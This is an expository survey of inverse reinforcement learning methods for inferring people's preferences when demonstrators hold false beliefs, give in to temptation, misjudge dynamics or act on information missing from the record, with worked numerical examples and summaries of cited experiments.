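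Someone who prefers the café and thinks it is open values going there at 10 − 3 = 7 and going to the bakery at 4 − 1 = 3. Under the softmax model, they choose the café with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98.2%. At the locked door, going to the bakery is worth 4 − 4 = 0, the same as skipping lunch, so they go to the bakery with probability 50%. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

| Favourite | Belief about the café | Walks to the café | Then goes to the bakery | Both |
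|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | Open | 98.2% | 50% | 49.1% |
| Café | Closed | 0.25% | 50% | 0.12% |
| Bakery | Open | 0.03% | 99.8% | 0.03% |
| Bakery | Closed | 0.25% | 99.8% | 0.25% |

If all four rows are equally likely in advance, the probability that the person prefers the café is above 99%. A learner who assumes that the person knew the café was closed can use only the two "closed" rows. In those rows the first walk was pointless and equally unlikely under both preferences, so it gives no evidence about which one the person has. The long walk back is twice as likely for someone who prefers the bakery, so this learner assigns a 67% probability to the bakery being the favourite.

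Some behaviour doesn't settle what a person prefers, even for a learner who allows for false beliefs. Suppose the person had gone straight to the bakery. This counts against only one row, the café lover who thinks the café is open. With equal priors, there is still a 34% chance that the person prefers the café. If the learner instead starts out 95% sure that people expect the café to be open, the same trip lowers that chance to 6%. There is a general proof that beliefs and rewards can trade off against each other.

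Uncertainty can also make preferences easier to infer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, and shows that harder decisions reveal more about how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other. When the right answer is obvious, people choose it regardless of how they weigh the two mistakes.

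### How people read desires and beliefs from movement

Cognitive scientists developed this method to explain how people understand each other. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) used MDPs, in which the agent cannot hold false beliefs. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) added the agent's beliefs to the model. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested the method most thoroughly.

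In their first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. In one scenario, the student can see the Korean truck but walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that the student most wanted the Mexican truck, which had not come that day, and had expected to find it behind the building. If the far spot is empty instead, observers can no longer tell from the student's return which of the two missing trucks was the favourite. The participants' ratings and the model's predictions both reflected this uncertainty.

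This experiment gave participants neither the desires nor the beliefs, but the second experiment gave them the desires. Baker and colleagues told 176 people that someone preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and asked them to infer from that person's path where three hidden food carts stood. The table gives the correlations between the average human judgements and four models: the full POMDP model, two simplified versions of it, and a set of motion cues with no model of the mind.

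| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations (desires known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving out false beliefs made the inferred desires worse too, as in the café example. But the 0.91 correlation for desires is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the 73 scenarios fall into seven types and people's ratings of desire hardly varied within a type. When Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions about desire had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.07). They also excluded five other scenarios from the analysis because the behaviour in them did not fit a rational agent.

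The experiments also measure agreement with human observers, who can be wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate how rational others are. A learner that reproduces human judgements perfectly would share this error.

People seem to use such inferences to decide whom to learn from. In the treasure-hunt game of *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, players could pay to watch someone who knew which wizard held an amulet but might be after a different treasure. Participants watched for an average of 2.9 steps on one map and 7.0 steps on a version with two more wizards. A model that inferred the other player's goal and stopped watching once further steps were not worth their cost predicted about 3 and 7 steps.

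### False beliefs and temptation

People can be wrong about their own future choices as well as about the world. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that accounts for both kinds of mistake. Their agents use hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience.

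With k = 1, a doughnut worth 6 that is three steps away counts as 6/4 = 1.5, and a café meal worth 10 that is five steps away counts as 10/6 ≈ 1.67, so the agent sets off for the café. Two steps later, the doughnut counts as 6/2 = 3 and the meal as 10/4 = 2.5, so the agent stops for the doughnut. A "naive" agent does not foresee this change of mind, whereas a "sophisticated" one does and may take a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop.

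The learner jointly estimates the agent's utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise level and type (naive, sophisticated or neither), so different combinations can explain the same path. Suppose an agent takes the long way to a vegetarian café and passes a closed noodle shop. It may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or it may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The path suggests that the agent likes noodles a lot if it was sure the shop was open, but is no evidence about its taste for them if it knew the shop was closed.

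In another test, the agent chose doughnuts in two episodes out of three and the vegetarian café in the other. The learner favored the café only slightly, with a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred it. A version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people, and 54% said the agent preferred the café, with a margin of 7 points either way, so there was no clear majority. The experiment shows that the more frequent choice need not be the preferred one, but it does not show that people reliably recognize when temptation explains a choice.

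Evans and colleagues also assume that "prefers" refers to the undiscounted utilities. This definition gives priority to what the agent wants when setting out for the café over what the agent wants outside the doughnut shop. Someone who believes that the doughnut was the better choice at that moment could accept every step of the inference and still reject the conclusion.

### A wrong idea of how things work

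A demonstrator can see everything and still misjudge what their actions will do. Someone playing a landing game may fire the engine too late because they underestimate gravity, and an ordinary IRL method would infer that they do not mind crashing.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, deal with this in two stages. They first watch the user perform tasks whose rewards they know, and look for the internal dynamics model, T̂, that makes the user's actions most likely under a softmax policy. They compute the policy's Q values from the usual Bellman equation, using each task's known reward and replacing the true transition probabilities with T̂, which is the same for every task. They then keep T̂ fixed and use it to infer rewards in new tasks.

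Even with known rewards, one training task may not be enough to recover the user's model. The fitted model can predict that every action leads straight to the goal, which makes anything the user does look sensible. Training on several tasks with different goals rules this out, because the same button press cannot lead straight to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T̂ to outcomes that some action could really produce, which improved accuracy when the user's model was close to the truth.

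In a simulated grid world, standard IRL failed to recover the reward from a user with a wrong model of the controls, while the two-stage method recovered it accurately. A third method, which estimated the rewards and the user's model together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. The two-stage method's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the known rewards in its first stage. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm could in principle work without them, but this usually makes the internal model too hard to learn.

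They then tested 12 people on the Lunar Lander game, with nine landing sites as the tasks. The best-fitting internal model had a slower game speed than the real game. Their assistant used this model to predict where the player meant each key press to take the lander, then replaced the press with the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

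The assistance also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%. A slower lander is probably easier for anyone to control, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that the fitted model matches what the players believed. A control group with a lander slowed by the same amount, but without the inferred model, would help separate the two explanations.

Xaq Pitkow, Paul Schrater and others estimate the demonstrator's reward and internal model together, a method they call inverse rational control. They first applied it to foraging in *Inverse Rational Control* (2018), then to continuous movement in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. The later work simulates an experiment in which an animal steers towards "fireflies". The experimenter knows how the task works and sees the animal's path, but not its noisy sensations. The parameters θ describe the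 animal's rewards, its idea of the dynamics and the noise in its senses.

The researchers train one neural network that takes θ as an input and can act as any agent in the family, so they don't have to solve a new POMDP for every candidate θ. They then sample sensations that an animal with the current θ might have had along the observed path, adjust θ to make the path and those sensations more likely, and repeat.

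The method recovered the true parameters of simulated agents. The experimenter had already written the formula for the reward, so the method had to estimate only its parameters. The simulated agents also came from the same family that the method searched. The test therefore shows that the estimation works when its assumptions hold, but it did not examine whether real animals meet those assumptions.

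### When the demonstrator is still learning

In all these methods, the demonstrators know what they like, even if they are wrong about the world. But a person new to a film service may have to try several genres to find out which they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstrator who discovers the reward R* by acting and receiving rewards, while the learner sees only the demonstrator's actions.

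A weaker assumption is that the demonstrator has "no regret". Over T rounds, its total loss compared with always taking the best action is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The learner can then find the best action by guessing that it is whatever the demonstrator did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 + f(T), only 1 more than the demonstrator's bound. With several states, the learner remembers the last action in each, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

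The rest of the reward cannot be inferred under this assumption. A demonstrator that takes the same action in every round has no regret if that action is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0, but it also has no regret if all actions are equally good. Further observation cannot distinguish these two cases, so for any inference method there is a case in which the total error grows in proportion to T.

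The second assumption is that the demonstrator follows a softmax policy based on its current estimate of the reward, and that the estimate converges to the truth. The learner can then use the share of rounds p(a) in which each action occurred:

R(a) = (1/β)(log p(a) − average of log p over all actions) + constant,

where β is the sharpness of the softmax. If the demonstrator's errors add up to at most about √T, the learner's errors grow at nearly the same rate, so its average error per round also shrinks towards zero. The learner must know β, and it must fix the sum of the rewards, because adding a constant to all of them changes no choice. The error bound also grows as the rarest action becomes rarer. So the learner can work out the full reward only because the demonstrator never stops choosing inferior actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that similar guarantees hold for predicting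 the demonstrator's choice probabilities, but have not proved it.

Which assumption is right matters a great deal. Suppose a viewer tries ten genres once each and then watches thrillers for 90 evenings. With β = 1, the softmax formula puts thrillers ln 91 ≈ 4.5 above each of the other nine genres. But the viewer may have found comedies almost as good and hated horror. The learner is probably right about thrillers, but it rates the other nine equally only because the viewer tried each of them once.

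### Using language models to fill in the gaps

Inverse planning needs a list of possible goals and beliefs, and a way to calculate how someone with a given goal and set of beliefs would act. Researchers can write these down for a campus with three food trucks, but everyday life has far too many possibilities. Language models can generate the possible goals and beliefs and estimate how someone who held them would act.

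Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, used a language model to propose hypotheses about a person's preferences and estimate how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis. Ordinary code then applied Bayes' rule. In their main test, someone walks through several rooms towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, and goes back to a Chinese one, passing up an open Mexican one. The correct hypothesis, out of 20, is that the person prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. The method assigned this hypothesis a probability of 48.4%. The same language model, GPT-4o, assigned it 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when told to reason step by step.

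Doing the arithmetic outside the language model made the most difference for small models, some of which estimated the likelihoods well enough but combined them badly. It made no difference for GPT-4o.

A second test used questions from the MMToM-QA benchmark about people searching for things in an apartment. With text descriptions and GPT-4, the method answered 67.5% of the questions about goals correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for humans. The gain over GPT-4 alone was much smaller when the person had a false belief, which is where allowing for false beliefs matters most. In those cases the method scored 46.6%, compared with 42.7% for GPT-4 alone and 76.7% for humans.

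*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* improves the likelihoods instead. Its authors trained a small language model on simulated household activity and used it to steer a much larger one:

π(a) ∝ π_large(a) × π_trained(a) / π_untrained(a).

If training doubles the probability the small model gives to opening the fridge, the large model's probability for that action also doubles, before rescaling. This combines the large model's general knowledge with what the small model learned about how people in the simulator pursue their goals.

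Steering a 405-billion-parameter Llama model in this way raised its score on the text-only false-belief questions to 75.5%, close to the human figure. On questions about the goal of someone who had just updated a belief, steering raised the score from 21.3% to 76.5%. Over the whole benchmark, which includes video as well as text, the steered model scored 81.3%, compared with 93.0% for humans. The training data came from the same apartment simulator as the benchmark, but scores stayed near 80% when the researchers moved the stories to settings such as a medieval castle or outer space.

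All these systems used language models released between 2023 and early 2025, so the unaided models' scores do not show what current models can do.

### Signs that the inference has gone wrong

Bayes' rule divides the probability among the hypotheses on the list, even if all of them are bad. In the café example, the learner that assumed full knowledge was 67% sure of the wrong answer, although its best hypothesis gave the observed behaviour a probability of only 0.25%. Someone who tossed a coin at both decisions would have behaved that way 25% of the time. Adding a random chooser to the list reveals the problem, because it makes the behaviour at least 100 times as probable as either of that learner's hypotheses does. The correct explanation gives the behaviour a probability of 49.1%, only about twice the coin-tosser's, so a single lunch is weak evidence of a false belief.

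GPT-4o's list of hypotheses for Gelpí and colleagues included a random chooser of this kind. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, no strong preference could explain the path. Their method moved 41.8% of the probability to three hypotheses about random, changeable or convenience-driven choices. A language model can also leave out the true explanation because that explanation is unusual, and Gelpí and colleagues warn that the model may propose stereotypes instead. Generating several lists with different prompts and checking whether the conclusion changes would reveal some of these gaps.

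A wrong planning model is harder to notice, because the fit can still look good. Even the sharpness of the softmax can determine the result. In the café example, multiplying the values by 0.1 before applying the softmax lowers the probability that the person prefers the café from over 99% to 53%. Alali, Lan and colleagues tested the effect of sharpness in a simulated rescue maze in *Decision-Theoretic Learning of Human Perception in Uncertain Environments*. The reward was known, and the task was to infer which of 32 possible mazes the simulated rescuer was in. They tried six levels between 0.001 and 100. Accuracy was best at 10, slightly worse at 100, and poor at the lowest levels.

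A learner can at least repeat the analysis with different settings and report whether the inferred preference changes. A stronger check is to give demonstrators tasks with known rewards, as Reddy and colleagues did, then fit the planning model on some of the tasks and test how well it predicts behaviour on the others.

If a bias and a preference lead to the same behaviour, fitting that behaviour better will not distinguish them, so the learner needs to observe the person in a different situation. Evans and colleagues showed 31 people an agent who heads for a vegetarian café but turns into a doughnut shop on the way, although another doughnut shop is closer to the starting point. Some participants wrote that the agent did not know about the closer shop, some that it preferred the second shop's doughnuts, and some that it gave in to temptation. Telling the agent about the closer shop would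 test the first explanation, since an agent who just wanted a doughnut would then go there. Moving the second shop away from the route to the café would distinguish the other two, because an agent who prefers that shop's doughnuts would still go there, while one who was only tempted would continue to the café.

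## Inferring preferences when the record omits what the demonstrator knew

In medical and driving records, the learner usually knows less than the demonstrator because the record omits something the demonstrator acted on, such as a blood pressure that a doctor checked but nobody wrote down. The usual remedy is to give each demonstration an unobserved variable z that represents the missing information. The learner could estimate z for each demonstration if it knew what people want in each context, and could learn what they want if it knew every z, but it starts out knowing neither.

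### Sorting demonstrations while learning rewards

Suppose z takes one of K values, and value k has its own reward function R_k and prior probability ρ_k. The likelihood of the whole dataset is

P(data) = Πᵢ Σₖ ρₖ Πₜ π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ; Rₖ),

where i runs over demonstrations and t over time steps. Expectation-maximization (EM) looks for the ρₖ and Rₖ that make this as large as possible, by alternating between two steps. The E-step takes the current guesses and calculates the probability wᵢₖ that demonstration i came from context k:

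wᵢₖ = ρₖ Πₜ π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ; Rₖ) / Σⱼ ρⱼ Πₜ π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ; Rⱼ).

The M-step sets each ρₖ to the average of the wᵢₖ and refits each reward by ordinary IRL, counting demonstration i with weight wᵢₖ.

For example, suppose a driver passes four similar junctions, turning left at three and right at one. Under the learner's current estimates, drivers turn left with probability 0.8 in one context and 0.3 in the other, and the two contexts are equally common. The four turns have probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.102 in the first context and 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.019 in the second, so the probability that the driver was in the first context is 0.102/(0.102 + 0.019), or about 0.84. The M-step then gives this trip a weight of 0.84 when fitting the first context's reward and 0.16 when fitting the second's.

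Another driver turns left once and right three times. The E-step gives this trip a 6% probability of belonging to the first context. Refitting on both trips changes the probability of turning left from 0.8 to 0.72 in the first context and from 0.3 to 0.32 in the second. If the turns have no later consequences, then under the softmax model turning left in the first context is worth ln(0.72/0.28) ≈ 0.94 more than turning right, down from 1.39.

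The two contexts have moved closer together, and further rounds would bring them closer still. No pair of contexts makes these two trips more likely than a single context in which drivers turn left half the time. If each driver had made eight turns in the same proportions, contexts with left-turn probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 would make the records about twice as likely as the single context does. EM can separate contexts only if each demonstration contains enough choices made under the same z.

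*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) combined EM with IRL in this way. One test used 12 paths across a small grid with puddles, five from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The algorithm allowed for five contexts but found only two distinct policies, and the other three were copies. It assigned the unambiguous paths to the correct expert. One path from the expert who ignored puddles could have come from either, and the algorithm gave it a 0.3 probability of belonging to the expert who avoided them.

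In another experiment, a person drove in a highway simulator in four styles, ranging from safe to "nasty", in which the person hit every car and did not mind leaving the road. The learner then saw a new trip, used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each context, and acted on the average of the contexts' rewards, weighted by those probabilities. (Robots that infer a user's type while working with them take the same step.) This worked better than learning from the new trip alone or treating all the trips as examples of a single driving style.

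### What z can change

In these mixtures z changes the reward, whereas in Doshi-Velez and Konidaris's original hidden-parameter model it changes only the dynamics. The learner can estimate a z that changes the dynamics from what happens after each action, without assuming anything about what the demonstrator wants. If z changes only the reward, the demonstrator's choices are the only evidence of it.

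Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested their model on balancing poles of different lengths and weights on a moving cart. After 50 observations of a new pole, it predicted changes in the pole's angular velocity with about a sixth of the error of a model that pooled all the poles. Yet the best action for every pole was to push the cart in the direction the pole was falling, so a learner who saw only an expert's actions could not infer the pole's length and would not need to.

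Letting z change both the dynamics and the reward is the cautious choice when nobody knows what the record omits. But an unexpected treatment can then mean either that the doctor expected this patient to respond differently or that the doctor wanted something different for them. Choices alone often can't distinguish these explanations, though recorded outcomes can help.

The learner also has to decide what values z can take. If z takes a few separate values, the demonstrations fall into groups that an analyst can inspect and name. A continuous z suits things like weight or caution, which vary by degrees, and lets the learner use demonstrations from one context to learn about similar ones. But a continuous z has no natural scale, because doubling every value of z and halving its effect leaves all the predictions unchanged. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris set the scale by fixing one of the hidden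 weights at 1 for every pole, so that the function attached to it describes the average dynamics.

With enough related demonstrations, a neural network can learn what the contexts are. In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) trained such a network on unlabelled demonstrations of different but related tasks. The network could then infer the reward for a new task of similar structure from a single demonstration. One demonstration is enough because most of the information comes from the earlier tasks, so the network is likely to infer the wrong reward for someone whose goals are unlike any in those tasks.

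If the context can change during a demonstration, the model needs a rule for how it changes. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), the next intention depends on the current one through a table of transition probabilities. At each time step, the *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* instead multiplies how likely an intention is in the recorded circumstances by how well it explains the action. The E-step can then treat each time step separately, which makes it fast. But the demonstrator's previous action is evidence about the current intention only if the recorded circumstances include that action.

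### How many contexts

The model is ordinary IRL when the number of contexts, K, is 1. With as many contexts as demonstrations, each demonstration has its own reward, and the other demonstrations don't help the learner infer it. An analyst who knows that there are, say, three treatment protocols can set K to 3, but often nobody knows the number.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a Dirichlet process to let the data influence the number of contexts. Before the learner looks at a demonstration's actions, the demonstration belongs to an existing context with probability proportional to the number of other demonstrations there, and to a new context with probability proportional to a constant α. If α is 1 and nine other demonstrations are split six to three, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The learner multiplies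 each of these by the probability of the actions under that context's reward. A new context therefore has to explain the actions considerably better than the existing ones to be worth adding.

The table shows average results over ten datasets for this method and EM in a highway simulator with three driving styles and three demonstrations of each. "Loss" is the value a driver would lose by following the best policy for the inferred reward instead of the best policy for the true reward.

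| Method | Contexts found | Loss on the demonstrations | Loss on a new trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate IRL for each demonstration | – | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| EM with up to 3 contexts | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| EM with up to 6 contexts | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process | 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when it had exactly the right number of contexts. It can get stuck in a local optimum, and with no extra contexts it often merged two styles and could not separate them again. Combining demonstrations from different drivers was much worse than not combining any. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) reduces this risk by grouping the demonstrations by their features before EM begins, so EM starts from a plausible division.

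The number of contexts a Dirichlet process finds may not match the number of kinds of people in the data. In a second test, four people with different styles each played three rounds of a Mario game. The method found five contexts because it split one player's rounds between two of them. It also grouped one of the coin collector's rounds with the expert player's. The rewards still made sense. For example, the coin collector's context had a reward of 1.00 for collecting a coin and −0.81 for killing an enemy.

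All the players also wanted to reach the end of the level. A model that learns each reward from scratch has to relearn this goal for each context. The network in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has a base shared by all contexts and a small part for each context that turns the base's output into rewards. It adds new parts as it finds new contexts.

### When the record includes the context

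The problem is much easier if the record includes the context c. For example, Belogolovsky and colleagues learn from the treatment of sepsis patients whose age and weight are known. They cite evidence that the blood pressure below which organs are at risk differs between patient groups, so a single reward for the "average patient" would be wrong for many people.

In the version they analyse mathematically, the reward is

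R_c(s) = cᵀWφ(s),

where φ(s) lists the features of the state and W is a table of weights that the learner has to find. If there are two basic types of patient, a patient who is halfway between them has c = (0.5, 0.5), and the reward is the average of the two types' rewards. Write μ_c* for the discounted feature totals that the expert achieves in context c, and μ_c(W) for those of the best policy under the learned reward. The learner minimises

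Loss(W) = average over c of cᵀW(μ_c(W) − μ_c*).

This is how much better the best policy would do than the expert's if the learned reward were the true one. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the expert's policy is optimal in every context.

There is no E-step, because the learner doesn't have to infer the context. The loss is also convex in W, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. One demonstration per context can be enough, since every demonstration helps estimate the same table W, and the learner can calculate a reward for a patient with a new combination of age and weight. All of this depends on c containing everything that mattered to the physicians. If they also considered how frail a patient looked, the learner would mistake their response to frailty for error or for a response to age.

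### Steps the learner could not see

A single z for each demonstration suits a hidden fact that stays fixed throughout. If the missing information changes during the demonstration, the hidden variable is instead the missing part of the trajectory. For example, a worker may walk behind a shelf, or a camera may record the position of a hand but not how hard it grips.

Bogert (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications*, adapted maximum entropy IRL to such gaps. This method counts how often the demonstrator's trajectories contain each feature, such as reaching a goal or making a move. It then looks for weights θ so that the distribution

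P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σₖ θₖ × count of feature k)

produces the same counts on average. If some steps are hidden, the learner cannot count their features. Leaving those steps out makes whatever happened there look worthless. In Bogert's simulation of a drone tracking a fugitive, trees hid the column of the map that contained the fugitive's destination. A learner that ignored the hidden squares could not give the destination any value, and its errors rose sharply.

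EM replaces the missing counts with expected ones. In the E-step, the learner weights each possible completion of a trajectory by its probability under the current reward and averages the counts. The M-step refits the reward to those averages.

Bogert used expectation-maximization to teach a robot arm to sort balls by watching a person. Half of the 24 balls were soft clay and needed a gentle grip. The cameras could not record the grip, but gentle movements took slightly longer on average. Suppose a slow movement follows 40% of gentle grips and 20% of firm ones. If the current reward estimate makes both grips equally likely, the E-step counts a slow movement as two-thirds of a gentle grip and one-third of a firm one.

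The robot damaged no balls when it used the reward from EM, the same as a control that learned from the person's true grips. It damaged 11 with the reward from a learner that discarded the incomplete steps, and five with the reward from a learner that matched the counts only for visible states. In the last case, the robot also handled one type of hard ball gently and dropped more balls as a result.

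The number of completions grows exponentially with the length of the gap. With ten hidden states and four actions, a gap of five steps has 40⁵, or about 100 million, completions. For longer gaps, Bogert replaced the full sum with a random sample, which the learner produces by changing one hidden state or action at a time. The problem is also no longer convex, so he ran EM from several starting points and kept the solution with the highest entropy.

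Sometimes the learner sees no step directly but has a noisy clue about each one. In an experiment by Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, a robot hid in a room and listened to another robot patrolling a corridor. It had to learn the patrol route and reach a goal without being seen. Sound intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a single reading says roughly how far away the patroller is, and the change in intensity during a step shows whether it is approaching. The probability of a trajectory given the sounds is

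P(trajectory | sounds) ∝ P(sounds | trajectory) × P(trajectory).

The last factor contains the rules of movement and the policy for the current reward. It lets the learner discount a reading that would put the patroller at the wrong end of the corridor. In physical runs, the intruder succeeded in 7 of 10 with the EM method, 4 of 10 with a simpler method that chose the best match for each sound separately, and 1 of 10 when it set off at a random time. With so few runs, the gap between 7 and 4 could be due to chance, though simulations also favoured the EM method when there was a lot of noise.

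*A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2021) deals with observations that might have nothing to do with the demonstrator. The learner watched a simulated robot arm sort onions while a person walked past in a shirt of the same blue as the robot's gripper. The model gives each observation a hidden label for its source. When the learner had rough probabilities for the sources, four demonstrations were enough to bring its error close to zero. Without those probabilities, more demonstrations did not reduce the error. The method also requires a list, made in advance, of every possible source of confusion.

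In all these methods, the learner fills gaps in the record with what a demonstrator with the currently estimated reward would probably have done. The more it has to fill in, the less the data can contradict that estimate. If a patroller always rests where nobody can see or hear it, then hurries to make up the time, the learner will infer that the patroller kept the same steady pace there as elsewhere.

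### How much missing information would it take?

An analyst may have no idea what is missing from a dataset and still want to know whether the omissions matter. Minimum-perturbation IRL, the method of Benac and colleagues, looks for the smallest set of hidden variables that would make the recorded decisions look optimal. With one vector zₙ for each trajectory, the objective is

minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖ subject to Σₙ,ₜ (mismatch between aₙₜ and the best action given zₙ and xₙₜ) ≤ ζ.

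Here x is the recorded part of the state and ζ is the amount of mismatch the analyst will tolerate. If every hidden variable zₙ is zero, this is ordinary IRL, and ζ cannot be lower than the mismatch that ordinary IRL leaves. As the analyst lowers ζ below that level, the hidden variables have to account for more of the choices.

The size of z means nothing until its effect on the reward has a fixed scale. Suppose the reward for action a is φₐz + ψₐx. Dividing every z by 1,000 and multiplying every φₐ by 1,000 changes neither the reward nor the behaviour, but the "missing information" seems to shrink to almost nothing. Benac and colleagues therefore leave the learner no free multiplier:

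r(zₙ, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) zₙ,ₖ,ₐ.

The base reward r̄ is the same for all trajectories. Each μₖ is a point in the space of recorded states, and κ measures how close x is to that point. κ equals 1 at the point, 0.61 at a distance of one bandwidth (a width the analyst sets), and nearly 0 far away. A coefficient of 2 adds about 2 to the reward of an action near the point, for that trajectory only. The size of zₙ is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, each counted once per trajectory even if it affects many decisions.

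The sharpness of the softmax must also be set. Benac and colleagues make the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/0.3). In a single choice between two equally good actions, a perturbation of 0.3 × ln 99 ≈ 1.4 raises the probability of one of them from 50% to 99%. Without the division by 0.3, the same change would require a perturbation of about 4.6.

Training has two phases. In the first, every zₙ is zero, and the learner fits the base reward and the Q values to the recorded actions. The transition probabilities are unknown, so the learner cannot solve the Bellman equation exactly. Instead, it penalizes Q values that differ from the reward plus the value of the next recorded state.

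In the second phase, the learner freezes the base reward and fits the zₙ, the points μₖ and the Q values. It keeps the Bellman penalty and adds two more. The first penalizes large zₙ, which pushes most of the coefficients to nearly zero. The second penalizes changes in the Q values for z = 0 from those of the first phase. Without the second, the learner could improve the fit by changing the policy for everyone, and the size of z would understate what is missing.

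Ordinary IRL infers the frozen base reward from the incomplete record, so it still treats the effects of the missing context as error. The second phase measures how far each trajectory departs from that reward but does not correct the reward.

Benac and colleagues first tested the method on simulated navigation, where they knew what was missing. The learner's data included only positions, while the expert also knew which way to turn at certain places. In the simplest task, the expert walked to a central square and then went left or right, depending on a hidden variable. Ordinary IRL matched 99.9% of the actions outside the square but only 67.9% inside it. Minimum-perturbation IRL matched 99.6% of the actions inside the square, and its perturbations were concentrated around it.

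Two more tasks had a second turning point. When one hidden variable determined both turns, the average size of z was 1.1, about the same as the 1.2 for a single turn. When each turn had its own hidden variable, the average size rose to 2.7. The size of z therefore increased with the amount of hidden information, not with the number of decisions that information affected.

The other tests used a cancer-treatment simulator, with 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy, and the records of 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, the clinicians in intensive care could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. Benac and colleagues hid different parts of each record from the learner.

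| Data the learner received | Accuracy of ordinary IRL | Accuracy with z | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer: all but one tissue measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer: time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer: time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
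| Intensive care: time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In intensive care, the size of z fell from 13.66 to 5.63 when the learner received all the clinical variables, but hardly changed when it received only variables that carry little information about treatment. So the measure depends on how relevant the missing information is to the decisions, not on the number of missing columns. The sizes for cancer and intensive care are not comparable because the two tests differ in the number of actions, the length of the trajectories and the number of points μₖ.

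The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the learner estimates each zₙ from the same actions it then tries to match. With 30 points and four possible treatments, each stay in intensive care has 120 coefficients, and the records contain about 100,000 decisions, or roughly 59 per stay. The penalty keeps most coefficients small, but a model with twice as many coefficients as decisions can reach 90% accuracy without having found anything the clinicians knew.

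The 5.63 that remains with the full record estimates how much more the clinicians must have known if their decisions were close to optimal. It is not evidence that those decisions were close to optimal, and Benac and colleagues do not claim to recover what the clinicians knew beyond the record.

### Missing facts, different values and plain errors

In the simplest navigation task, the expert goes left on some trips and right on others because it knows which exit carries the reward. The same proportions of left and right turns could also come from travellers who all know both exits are open but differ in which they prefer, or from travellers who have no preference and toss a coin in the central square. The record would be the same in all three cases, so minimum-perturbation IRL would return about 1.2 for each.

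The formula for r(zₙ, x, a) shows why. It gives each trajectory its own reward, and a mixture of intentions represents people with different values in the same way. Benac and colleagues attribute the differences between trajectories to missing information, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues attribute them to different intentions, and ordinary IRL treats them as error. The choice among these explanations affects how to act on the result. Missing information is a reason to record more, a difference in values is a reason to ask whose values should count, and an assistant should not copy errors.

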